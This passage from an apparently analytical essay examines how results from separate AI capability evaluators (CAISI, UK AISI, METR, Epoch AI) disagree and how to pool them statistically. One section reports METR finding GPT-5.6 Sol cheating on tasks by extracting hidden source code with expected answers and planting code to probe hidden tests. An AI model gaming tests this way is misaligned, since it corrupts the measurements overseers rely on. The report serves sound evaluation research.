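Models and tests have changed a lot since then, and government institutes now often test models that outsiders can download. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026. CAISI ran the model on rented hardware with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. To rule out configuration errors, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond results.

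Although their multiple-choice results agreed, the two organisations reached different verdicts on the model's general level. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, DeepSeek's published results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI's put it level with the older GPT-5. The choice of tests probably accounts for some of this gap, since CAISI chose some of its nine benchmarks itself, and evaluators with identical scores on every shared test can still summarise a model differently.

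CAISI found a similar gap for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest downloadable model for coding, in which it included cyber tasks. But on a software-engineering test that CAISI wrote itself to keep the questions out of the training data, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

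UK AISI has also tested the cyber skills of both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These two models therefore have reports from a developer, an American institute and a British one, which is close to what pooling would need, but the institutes used different tests. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included a set of hacking puzzles called CTF-Archive-Diamond, with a budget of one million tokens weighted by its own formula. UK AISI used its own tasks at four levels of difficulty, along with simulated networks for the model to attack. If the two pass rates differed, it would be impossible to tell whether the institutes disagreed about the model or had set it problems of different difficulty.

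In July 2026 the institutes instead worked together to evaluate the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published joint findings (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Working together lets the two staffs correct each other's mistakes before publication, but it leaves readers without separate results to compare.

There is even less to compare in biology. The two uplift ratios for novices in the first section are close, differing on the logarithmic scale by only about a third of the standard error of their difference. This is weak evidence about how closely evaluators of any one model would agree, because the volunteers did different tasks with different sets of models.

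### How far one evaluator can differ from itself

In Q, all variation beyond the stated standard errors counts as disagreement between evaluators. Some of it could arise within a single organisation, because repeating the same test can give different results or because the organisation could reasonably have scored the test another way.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) measured the first of these in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They ran one model 23 times with the same set-up on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that test the use of software tools, not dangerous capabilities. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Both the model's behaviour and the grading varied between runs. The grader was a second language model, which wrote new criteria for every task in every run before grading the answers. Human experts checked all 95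 tasks from one run and disagreed with the grader on 29.

With that standard deviation, two evaluators who each ran the benchmark once, in exactly the same way, would get scores six points apart on average. About half the time, their scores would differ by more than five points, enough to cross Reuel and colleagues' threshold.

An evaluator who published the usual standard error would have warned readers of most of this 19-point range. The ordinary formula for a pass rate gives a standard error of 4.7 points for 95 tasks at 69.4%. With that much chance error, the highest and lowest of 23 results would typically be about 18 points apart. The formula should even overstate the variation between reruns, because some tasks are always easy for a model and others are always too hard. The observed variation was still slightly higher than the formula's figure, which suggests that the changing criteria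 added some variation, although 23 runs are too few to be sure.

Chance matters more in the smallest tests. When UK AISI first evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model completed the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version with the same name completed the same AISI test in 6 of 10 attempts a month later, which is the result given in the first section. Q for the two pass rates is 2.0, and chance alone would produce a value that high about one time in six. The newer version was probably better, since it was also the first model to complete a second, harder network. But if two institutes had published these figures for "Claude Mythos Preview", readers could not have told whether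 the difference came from luck, a change in the model or the institutes' methods.

Estimates can also differ because they were made at different times. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. Two institutes using identical methods could therefore publish figures this far apart if they made their estimates three months apart.

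#### When the scoring rule changes the answer

An organisation can also get very different results from a single set of runs. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the software tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in another it planted code in its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

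METR then calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules:

| How METR treats the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval for the standard method excludes the other two estimates because it accounts for random variation in the runs and tasks but not for uncertainty about the rule. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

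In the notation of the last section, each rule has its own true value θ, and more runs would only make METR more certain of each value. The name "between-evaluator variance" is slightly misleading, because τ² measures how much θ varies between the set-ups and rules that evaluators choose, and much of that variation can occur within one organisation. If METR and another tester had each published a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol under different rules, τ² would have been very large even if their data were identical.

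METR also says it based its overall judgement partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI. Its conclusion that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art is therefore not fully independent of OpenAI's results.

Google DeepMind provides an older example. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, for which it gave the model one attempt at each task. When it later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts, the result was about 0.72, as Stein-Perlman recounts. A simple calculation with pass rates shows how this can happen. If a model has a 15% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is

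1 − 0.85⁸ = 0.73

Both numbers are valid, but they apply to different users, one who tries once and one who can try eight times and recognise a good result. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts, reasoning that someone could probably raise a model's 10% success rate much higher.

### What evaluators do differently

When two organisations test a model separately, they make many such choices without coordinating. The scaffold seems to matter most when a task requires the model to use tools. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested the four scaffolds supplied with the benchmark τ-bench (unrelated to τ²). Switching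 scaffolds changed one model's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it changed which models scored higher. Neither benchmark measures a dangerous capability, but cyber evaluations also depend on scaffolds.

Zhang and colleagues also show that evaluators can agree because their shared benchmark barely measures the model. On one data-retrieval benchmark, two leading models both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold handled nearly all of the task, including retrying failed requests and removing duplicates. The grader checked only the form of the answer, so it gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. When the researchers made the models do the work themselves and compared their answers with the correct records, eight models that had been indistinguishable ranged from 0 to 0.974. Two organisations using the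 original version would have had a Q near zero while learning almost nothing about the models.

For downloadable models, scores also depend on which company hosts the model. Epoch AI ran the same models on GPQA Diamond through several hosting companies and got different scores. Some hosts cut answers off early or rejected requests when they were busy, and Epoch AI counted these failed requests as wrong answers. One host ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Such faults were more common with new models, which evaluators most want to test quickly. The software interface also affects scores, and the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

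By contrast, changing the prompt and temperature had little effect on GPQA Diamond scores. Epoch AI tried several combinations with one of OpenAI's downloadable models and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain on a test of 198 questions.

#### Faults in cybersecurity benchmarks

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examines such choices in a field closer to dangerous capabilities. It audits eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models. In four benchmarks, over 95% of the questions mainly test knowledge. The other four involve tasks such as identifying the group behind an attack or the cause of a software flaw. A high score might indicate background knowledge useful to an attacker, but none of the benchmarks tests whether a model can break into a system.

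The audit found 15 recurring faults, some with very large effects. One benchmark had the software stop a model's output at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so the software cut it off before it gave any answers. Fixing the fault raised its score by 85.9 points.

Most faults changed the typical model's score much less than the worst-affected model's. When Berriche and colleagues changed the rule that extracts an answer from the model's text, the largest change in a score was 79.7 points, but the median was 1.3. When they changed how the prompt put the question, the largest change was 40 points and the median was 7. An exception was a fault in how some benchmarks format prompts, which affected only four models but left their scores a median of 81 points below those of their peers.

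A single variance may summarise this disagreement poorly. If evaluators' true values follow a normal distribution, moderate gaps are common and enormous ones almost never occur. The audit suggests that set-up errors instead produce many small differences and an occasional result that is wrong by almost the whole scale. A score near zero from a capable model should make an evaluator look for a broken test, but an outside reader who sees only a low pass rate on a dangerous-capability test may find it reassuring.

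Model rankings also changed. With a standardised set-up, nine of the ten models rose or fell by at least three places on at least one benchmark. The researchers also compared the rankings from two pairs of similar tasks, with each task in a pair taken from a different benchmark. The correlations were only 0.29 and 0.24, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. This was largely because one benchmark gave partial credit where the other didn't, and they treated alternative names for the same thing differently.

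### The joint testing exercise

The best evidence that set-ups matter less than all this suggests comes from coordinated tests by an international network of government institutes, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In the cyber part, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute tested a dangerous capability, hacking, in two downloadable models labelled Model E and Model F. The models attempted 40 professional-level puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 easier tasks from another called Intercode.

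The institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and access to two programming tools. Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time. A statistical model combined all the runs to estimate the effect of each change.

Most changes had little effect. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Removing one of the two tools lowered scores somewhat, but the models usually worked around this, for example by running Python through the remaining tool. New prompts lowered Model E's success rate on Intercode from 67.5% to about 62%, and Model F's from 56.5% to 55.6% or 50.8% depending on the prompt, but the effect of the prompts was not significant in the statistical model. Temperature had a larger effect on Model E, whose average Intercode score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15,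 but it hardly affected Model F. (The list of key findings at the end of the cyber part swaps the two models.) The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting, as both models succeeded on only about one Cybench attempt in ten.

These results are compatible with the larger effects that Epoch AI and Zhang and colleagues found by replacing the whole scaffold, because the institutes changed only single settings within one scaffold. Low success rates on Cybench also left little room for scores to fall. The models tested were weaker than the leading ones, and Seah and colleagues warn that a token limit that made no difference here could hold back a more capable model.

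Because the institutes shared a test set-up, they also shared its faults. One Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file the models had to open, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Another required a file from the internet that the test environment could not reach, and both models failed it every time. Signs of such problems appeared in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. Better models might have worked around these problems, but the published success rates may still be too low. A second institute using the same files would have repeated any such error.

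The exercise is therefore good evidence that modest changes of setting often make little difference. It doesn't measure how much the three institutes disagree, because the cyber part gives success rates by model, benchmark and setting, but not by institute. Each institute changed different settings, so even breaking down the later runs by institute would have mixed the effect of the institute with the effect of the setting, and only the baseline could separate the two. If each institute ran the baseline in full, the network already has three sets of results for the same two models on the same 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each task.

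## What changes when evaluators share tasks and test overlapping sets of models?

Pooling the three institutes' baseline runs with the basic formula would give misleading results. Both models succeeded on only about one Cybench attempt in ten, and the usual standard error shrinks as a pass rate approaches zero. The institutes also ran the same tasks, so their errors are not independent. Other evaluators often test different models, so a gap between two scores could come from the models or the organisations.

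### Extreme pass rates get too much weight

The earlier example of 1 and 50 successes showed that a low pass rate can dominate the average. In a milder invented example, evaluator A sees 5 successes in 100 attempts and evaluator B sees 50 in 100. Overall, 27.5% of attempts succeeded, but inverse-variance pooling gives about 12%.

The variances are 0.000475 for A and 0.0025 for B, so the weights are 2,105 and 400 and the pooled value is

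(2,105 × 0.05 + 400 × 0.50) / 2,505 = 0.122

*Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that proportions near 100% also get too much weight. If A had seen 95 successes, the pooled value would have been 88%.

Inverse-variance pooling tends to give too low a pass rate even when both evaluators measure the same true rate. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (Lista, 2016), a guide for particle physicists, shows this bias with two counts of the same quantity. A count that is too low by chance gets more weight than one that is too high, because its estimated variance is smaller. Suppose the true pass rate is 10% and two evaluators see 7 and 13 successes in 100 attempts. The formula gives 9.2%. Adding evaluators doesn't remove the bias, because each low result still gets extra weight. *When should meta‐analysis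 avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* (Jackson and White, 2018) lists this link between an estimate and its variance among the things that standard methods ignore without acknowledgement.

The formula fails when A sees no successes, because A's estimated variance is then zero and its weight is infinite. The pooled value becomes 0%, with a standard error of zero, for any result from B below 100%. A score of 100% also gets infinite weight, so the pooled value is undefined if one evaluator reports 0% and another reports 100%.

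Lista describes correcting this by recalculating each standard error from the pooled value and repeating until the pooled value stops changing. For pass rates, every evaluator then has the same p(1 − p), so the weights are proportional to the numbers of attempts and the invented results pool to 27.5%. *Correction for bias in meta‐analysis of little‐replicated studies* confirms that weighting by sample size removes the bias, but notes that it discards the information each study provides about its own precision. For example, an evaluator that ran ten tasks ten times each would get the same weight as one that ran a hundred different tasks once each.

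#### The log-odds scale

Researchers often pool proportions on the log-odds scale instead, where a pass rate p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). This scale has no upper or lower limit. The variance of a log-odds estimate is approximately

1/successes + 1/failures

A's 5 successes give log-odds of −2.94 with a variance of 0.21, and B's 50 give log-odds of 0 with a variance of 0.04. The weights are now 4.75 and 25, so B has over five times A's weight. The weighted average is −0.47, which converts back to 38%. The weight was n/(p(1 − p)) on the original scale and is np(1 − p) on the log-odds scale. For equal n, the original scale therefore gives more weight to results near 0% or 100%, while the log-odds scale gives more weight to results near 50%. The same two results pool to 12%, 27.5% or 38%, depending on the method.

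Log-odds also fail at zero successes, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to both the successes and the failures. If A sees 0 successes in 100 and B sees 50 in 100, this correction gives a pooled value of 47%. Adding 0.1 instead gives 49%, and adding 0.01 gives 49.9%. A's 100 failures barely affect these pooled values, although on the original scale they determine the result entirely.

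*Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C*, a review of lasting heart problems after a Covid-related inflammatory syndrome, faced this problem because seven of its ten studies reported no cases. The reviewers had planned to use log-odds, but they based their main analysis on a model of the raw counts and kept the log-odds method, with all three corrections, as a check. They also did not treat an I² of 0% as evidence of agreement, because so few events provide little information about how much the studies differ.

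Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*, review another popular scale, based on the arcsine function. Its variances depend only on the number of attempts, and it works when the success rate is zero, but its values are hard to interpret. The most common version also needs an "overall sample size" to convert the pooled result back into a percentage. No single size is clearly right, and different choices can give substantially different percentages. *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman‐Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta‐analysis* is about this problem.

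#### Modelling the counts directly

Lin and Xu recommend leaving out the transformation and the estimated variances altogether. If every attempt is independent and succeeds with chance p, the probability of seeing e successes in n attempts is proportional to

pᵉ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵉ

Multiplying this expression over the evaluators gives the likelihood of all their results together. This likelihood is highest when p equals total successes divided by total attempts, which is 27.5% for the invented results of 5 and 50. An evaluator with no successes contributes (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is strong evidence against a high pass rate but does not override the other evaluators' results. Results of 0 and 50 therefore give 25%, without any correction for the zero.

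The choice matters less when events are more common. Jackson and White reanalysed 12 trials of a treatment for smokers, one of which had a zero count. The standard method gave an odds ratio of 1.92, and modelling the counts gave 2.03.

Using a single p still assumes that all evaluators share the same true rate, and results of 5% and 50% clearly contradict that assumption. If the true rate were 27.5%, each result would be five standard errors away from it. Hierarchical models, discussed in the next section, give each evaluator its own p. But Lin and Xu warn that the software may fail to find a solution when there are fewer than about ten studies or events, and few AI models have ten evaluators.

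### Shared tasks make errors correlated

An evaluator's chance error has two sources. The model may answer differently when it tries the same task again, and another set of tasks might have been easier or harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. Their variances add up to the total variance. Evaluators who use the same tasks in the same way share identical data noise but have separate prediction noise.

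An example in Miller's paper makes it possible to calculate how strongly this correlates their results. Its tasks range evenly from impossible to certain for the model. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the variance of a single attempt at a given task averages 1/6. If an evaluator tries each task K times, the 1/6 becomes 1/(6K). When two evaluators test the same model on the same tasks, the correlation between their pass rates is the shared part of the variance divided by the whole:

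(1/12) / (1/12 + 1/(6K)) = K/(K + 2)

The correlation between evaluators' errors is 0.33 with one attempt per task and 0.8 with eight. More attempts make each evaluator's estimate more precise, but they also make the errors more correlated, because they reduce the independent error and leave the shared error unchanged.

Suppose three invented evaluators each try the same 116 tasks eight times. Under Miller's assumptions, each has a standard error s of 0.03, and the correlation ρ between any two of them is 0.8. The variance of their average is

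s²(1 + 2ρ)/3 = 0.0009 × 2.6/3 = 0.00078

so the combined standard error is 0.028. The inverse-variance formula, which assumes a correlation of zero, gives 0.017. Even an unlimited number of evaluators could not reduce the error below 0.027, because they would all be using the same 116 tasks.

#### Smaller errors when comparing evaluators

Correlation has the opposite effect on the difference between two evaluators, because the shared error cancels. Miller gives the formula for two models that answer the same questions, but it also works for two evaluators of one model:

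standard error of the difference = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

If two evaluators use different tasks and have independent errors of 0.03 each, the standard error of the difference between their results is 0.042. A six-point gap is then 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If they use the same tasks and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.019. The same gap is then 3.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about once in 600 times.

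Q has the same problem when calculated as if the errors were independent. Suppose the three evaluators report 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48. The ordinary calculation gives a Q of 2, its expected value if they all have the same true pass rate, and an I² of zero. Allowing for the correlation means dividing Q by 1 − ρ, or 0.2, which gives 10. Chance would produce a Q of 10 or more less than 1% of the time, and I² rises to 80%. The same cancellation probably occurred in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond comparison.

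Wang shows how much comparing results task by task can improve precision. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an ordinary comparison. Comparing their answers to each question and averaging over repeated attempts reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, prediction noise was typically larger than the data noise left after pairing, so repeated attempts helped considerably. If two evaluators test the same model with identical set-ups, the difference between their results should contain no data noise after pairing.

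This calculation requires results for each task, because two pass rates and their standard errors aren't enough to work out the correlation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the method beyond pairs, using one statistical model with a fixed effect for each AI model and a random effect for each question. This statistical model also works when some results are missing. Replacing the AI models in it with evaluators would allow a comparison of organisations that share only some of their tasks. In the invented example, sharing half the tasks would halve the correlation to 0.4, and the average of the three evaluators would have a standard error of 0.023.

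### These tasks or similar tasks?

Whether the choice of tasks counts as a source of error depends on what the pass rate is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of test items, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all the items that such a test could have included. The report, NIST AI 800-3, is from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI.

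For benchmark accuracy, only the variation between attempts matters. In the invented example, that is a fifth of each evaluator's variance, which gives a standard error of 0.013. These errors are independent, so averaging three evaluators reduces them in the usual way. For generalized accuracy, the choice of tasks matters too, and all three evaluators share that error:

| Standard error of | Inverse-variance method | Accuracy on these tasks | Accuracy on similar tasks |
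|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator's pass rate | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| The average of three evaluators | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.028 |
| The difference between two evaluators | 0.042 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The usual combined error of 0.017 is twice as large as it should be for the fixed tasks and much too small for similar tasks.

NIST's *New Report* describes the same effect for single evaluations. It summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, who tested 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. The ordinary standard error gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed set of questions, but valid for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions. Two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A statistical model that estimated each question's difficulty gave narrower intervals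 for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions.

Correlation also depends on the test. The models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. According to NIST, they answered each table question more consistently across attempts, but their accuracy varied more between table questions than between fallacy questions. Evaluators who shared the table questions would therefore have more strongly correlated errors than those who shared the fallacy questions, even with the same pass rates.

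Wang argues that evaluators usually care about an underlying ability and only occasionally about the fixed set of tasks, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public. That seems right for dangerous capabilities too, since an attacker won't choose the evaluator's targets. But generalized accuracy assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, and evaluators usually write or select them by hand. In the extreme case, UK AISI's ten attempts at one simulated corporate network can't be used to estimate how much a model's success would vary between networks. The standard error of 0.155 for 6 successes in 10 applies only to that network, even if a second institute tests on it too.

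### When evaluators score the same runs

Evaluators might go further and score the same recorded runs, each with its own grader or rules. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for a similar situation in social science, where many teams analyse one dataset. Standard pooling treats each team as having collected new data, so if a hundred teams did the same analysis and got the same answer, the pooled standard error would be ten times too small.

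Their method counts the data only once. When K teams contribute equally, it multiplies each team's variance by K before pooling. If every team has a standard error s, the combined error is then also s, however many teams there are. To allow for real differences between analyses, the method first estimates their variance τ² with a standard random-effects model and then pools using Ks² + τ² for each team. The combined standard error becomes

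√(s² + τ²/K)

More teams reduce the uncertainty about the average analysis, but not the uncertainty in the data.

Bartoš and colleagues tested this in simulations in which 3 to 300 analysts studied one dataset of 100 observations, with 10,000 repetitions for each combination of settings. When the analyses were identical, the new method's standard error matched the actual variation in the pooled estimate. Standard random-effects pooling gave standard errors that were too small, and its false-positive rate rose with the number of analysts. The new method's false-positive rate was slightly too high when there were few analysts, and its standard error was slightly too small when the analyses differed. Both methods had almost the same bias, so the new method mainly corrected the stated uncertainty.

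The adjustment can change a conclusion. One reanalysis pooled 1,667 versions of an analysis of whether teenagers who use more digital technology have lower well-being. The pooled coefficient was −0.01 with either method. Standard pooling gave an interval from −0.011 to −0.009, apparently overwhelming evidence of a tiny harm. Counting the data only once gave an interval from −0.03 to 0.01, which includes zero. Another reanalysis pooled results from 29 teams that had studied whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The adjustment lowered the pooled odds ratio only slightly, from 1.27 to 1.24, and widened the interval from 1.20–1.35 to 1.11–1.39, but the evidence of bias remained strong.

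The method suits confidential evaluations because it needs only each team's estimate and standard error. It slightly overstates the combined error when evaluators share tasks but do their own runs. In the invented example, it gives 0.030 instead of the exact 0.028.

Its first stage, however, seems to have the same weakness as Q. It attributes part of the spread between results to chance, although people scoring the same runs share nearly all their chance error. If three graders of the same runs got pass rates of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48, each with a standard error of 0.03, the standard method would estimate τ² as zero, even though the six-point range came entirely from the graders. Similarly, in one of the reanalyses, different adjustments of the same health data gave relative risks from 1.10 to 1.16, and the method estimated no variation between them.

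Bartoš and colleagues' method also requires the teams to estimate the same quantity. METR calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs, using a different rule for cheating each time. These are estimates of different quantities, so the method would not justify averaging them.

### How correlation can produce negative weights

The averages so far have had equal standard errors. When the standard errors differ, correlation also changes the best weights. Minimising the variance of a·y₁ + (1 − a)·y₂ with correlated errors gives

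a = (s₂² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

If the first evaluator has the larger error, its weight a is negative whenever ρ is greater than s₂/s₁. The average then falls outside the range of the two results.

Suppose invented evaluator A finds a pass rate of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.03, B finds 0.50 with a standard error of 0.06, and the correlation is 0.8. The best weights are 4/3 for A and −1/3 for B, and the pooled value is

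(4/3) × 0.40 − (1/3) × 0.50 = 0.367

which is lower than both results. Its standard error is 0.027, smaller than A's.

Nuclear physicists call this Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle, after R. W. Peelle, who described it in a 1987 memo. *Probabilistic interpretation of Peelle's pertinent puzzle and its resolution* (Hanson, Kawano and Talou, 2004) quotes the original, in which measurements of 1.5 and 1.0, each with an independent error of 10% and a fully shared error of 20%, have a weighted average of 0.88. *Defense of the Least Squares Solution to Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle* (2011) gives the weights as −0.24 and 1.24.

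The answer is reasonable if the shared error affects one measurement more than the other. Suppose B's score responds twice as strongly as A's to some fault in the tasks. If B's score is higher than A's, the most likely explanation is that the fault raised both, so the true value is probably below A's. *Defense of the Least Squares Solution to Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle* calculates that, with Peelle's errors, the true value has about an 80% chance of lying outside the range between the two measurements. Jones, Finn and Hengartner (2006), in *Regression with Strongly Correlated Data*, show that as the correlation approaches 1, two measurements with unequal errors determine the true value exactly, because the single shared error can be eliminated like an unknown in a pair of equations.

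But an analyst who misunderstands the shared error can get a negative weight by mistake. Peelle's percentages made the larger measurement's error larger only because the measurement was larger. Hanson and colleagues compare several interpretations of the shared error. If it is an unknown factor that multiplies both measurements, the average is between about 1.18 and 1.25, well within the range of the two measurements. If it is a background signal that affects the first measurement 1.5 times as much as the second, 0.88 is correct. They ask experimenters to report how their errors arise, because the right interpretation can't be determined from the numbers alone. The puzzle still causes trouble, and Cooper-Troendle (2026), in *Recommendations and Case Studies on Peelle’s Pertinent Puzzle*, says its most obvious symptom is a fitted model that is far too low overall.

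When two evaluators run the same tasks in the same way, the error they share should be the same size in both results. *Defense of the Least Squares Solution to Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle* proves that such an error can't produce negative weights, so a negative weight for either evaluator is a sign that someone misestimated the standard errors or the correlation.

Assuming a high correlation to be safe can also understate the combined error. Lista points out that this error rises with the correlation up to s₂/s₁, then falls. For A and B, it reaches its maximum of 0.030 at a correlation of 0.5, then falls to 0.017 at 0.95 and to zero at 1, which would imply that the pass rate is known exactly.

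*Averaging Measurements with Hidden Correlations and Asymmetric Errors* suggests keeping the ordinary inverse-variance weights but including the correlations when calculating the standard error. For A and B, this gives a pooled value of 0.42 with a standard error of 0.034. The pooled value is less precise than A's result alone, but it always lies between the two results, and a wrong guess about the correlation changes only its standard error.

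### Evaluators who test different models

When evaluators test different models, comparing their published scores can mislead even if every standard error is right. Suppose evaluator A scores model 1 at 30% and model 2 at 40%, while evaluator B scores model 2 at 55% and model 3 at 60%. The published scores for models 1 and 3 differ by 30 points, but B's score for model 2 is 15 points higher than A's, perhaps because B's tasks were easier or its scaffold was better. If B's scores are 15 points higher than A's would be for every model, A would have scored model 3 at 45%, only 15 points above model 1.

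The calculation adds up two differences, each within one evaluator:

(60 − 55) + (40 − 30) = 15

Any constant difference between evaluators A and B cancels, but the standard error is larger because the calculation uses four results instead of two. If each result has an independent standard error of 3 points, the linked gap has a standard error of 6 points and a 95% interval from 3 to 27. The direct comparison would give 22 to 38, which is narrower but doesn't allow for any difference between the evaluators. When each evaluator gives both its models the same tasks, some of the task error cancels too. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, which Miller uses as an illustration, the standard error of the linked gap falls to 4.2 points.

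Whether a shift is the same for every model also depends on the scale. In this example, a constant shift in log-odds would give model 3 the same 45%. But if B had scored model 3 at 95%, subtracting 15 points would give 80%, while the equivalent shift in log-odds would give 91%. A constant shift in percentage points makes little sense near the ends of the scale, since a model with 95% on A's test could not score 110% on B's.

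#### When the shift varies between models

B's scaffold might suit model 3 better than model 2. If it raised model 3's score by 25 points, A would have scored model 3 at 35%, and the real gap would be 5 points. If it raised the score by only 5 points, the gap would be 25. The four published scores fit both possibilities perfectly. They are just enough to estimate three models' abilities and one shift, so they can't also test whether the shift is constant.

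The evidence in the last section suggests that it often isn't. Changing the scaffold altered which models scored higher on one benchmark, and in the joint testing exercise a higher temperature lowered one model's scores while hardly affecting the other's. *AI Cartography* (2026) allows for this in a statistical model of leaderboard scores, which has separate terms for a system's architecture, the benchmark, the contributor and the deployment, and for every combination of them. If contributor and architecture have a combined effect, the gap between contributors depends on the system they are testing. Estimating such an effect takes many overlapping results, and the combined effect of all four factors still can't be separated from the leftover noise.

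A second shared model allows a rough check of whether the shift is constant. If A scored a model 4 at 50% and B scored it at 75%, the shift would be 25 points for model 4 and 15 for model 2. With standard errors of 3 points on each of the four scores, the 10-point difference between these shifts has a standard error of 6 points, so chance could easily explain it. UK AISI and CAISI are in about this position, since both tested the cyber skills of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. If their summary scores were comparable, the two models would give two estimates of the shift between the institutes, but only one comparison to test whether it is constant.

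#### When no model is shared

If evaluator A tests only models 1 and 2 and evaluator B tests only models 3 and 4, we can't tell from the scores whether a difference between the two pairs comes from the models or the evaluators. B's scores would be the same if models 3 and 4 were both 20 points better and its test were 20 points harder. We can still measure the gap between models 1 and 2 and the gap between models 3 and 4, but not the gap between the two pairs.

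A third evaluator who tested models 2 and 3 would connect them. Comparing models 1 and 4 would then require six scores from three evaluators. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the comparison has a standard error of 7.3 points. Each further evaluator in the chain adds more chance error and another assumption that the shift is constant. An analyst could instead assume that the evaluators' shifts average out to zero, but the answer would then depend on an assumption that no shared result could test.

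Linking also can't determine which evaluator is right. Model 3 scores 45% on A's scale and 60% on B's, though the gap between models 1 and 3 is 15 points on both. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model above 50%, the linked scores would show how the three models compare but not whether model 3 was above that threshold.

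## Which methods let disagreement widen the interval?

Inverse-variance pooling gives an interval from 0.42 to 0.48 for the three scattered results (0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, each with a standard error of 0.03). Other methods widen the interval based on the gaps between the results. Physicists usually multiply every error by a common factor, while medical statisticians usually add a variance for the differences between studies.

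### Birge's ratio

The physicist Raymond Birge proposed the simplest correction almost a century ago. It multiplies the combined standard error by

√(Q/(k − 1))

where k is the number of results. If only chance separates the results, the ratio is usually close to 1. For the scattered results it is √(50/2) = 5, so the combined error rises from 0.017 to 0.087 and the interval becomes 0.28 to 0.62. The pooled value stays at 0.45, because enlarging every error by the same factor doesn't change the relative weights.

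Particle physicists use the ratio routinely. The Particle Data Group's *Introduction* (2024) to its reference tables explains that a large Q probably means at least one experiment understated its error. Since the group can't tell which one, it assumes they all did, by the same factor. If two equally precise results are far apart, the enlarged error is half the gap between them.

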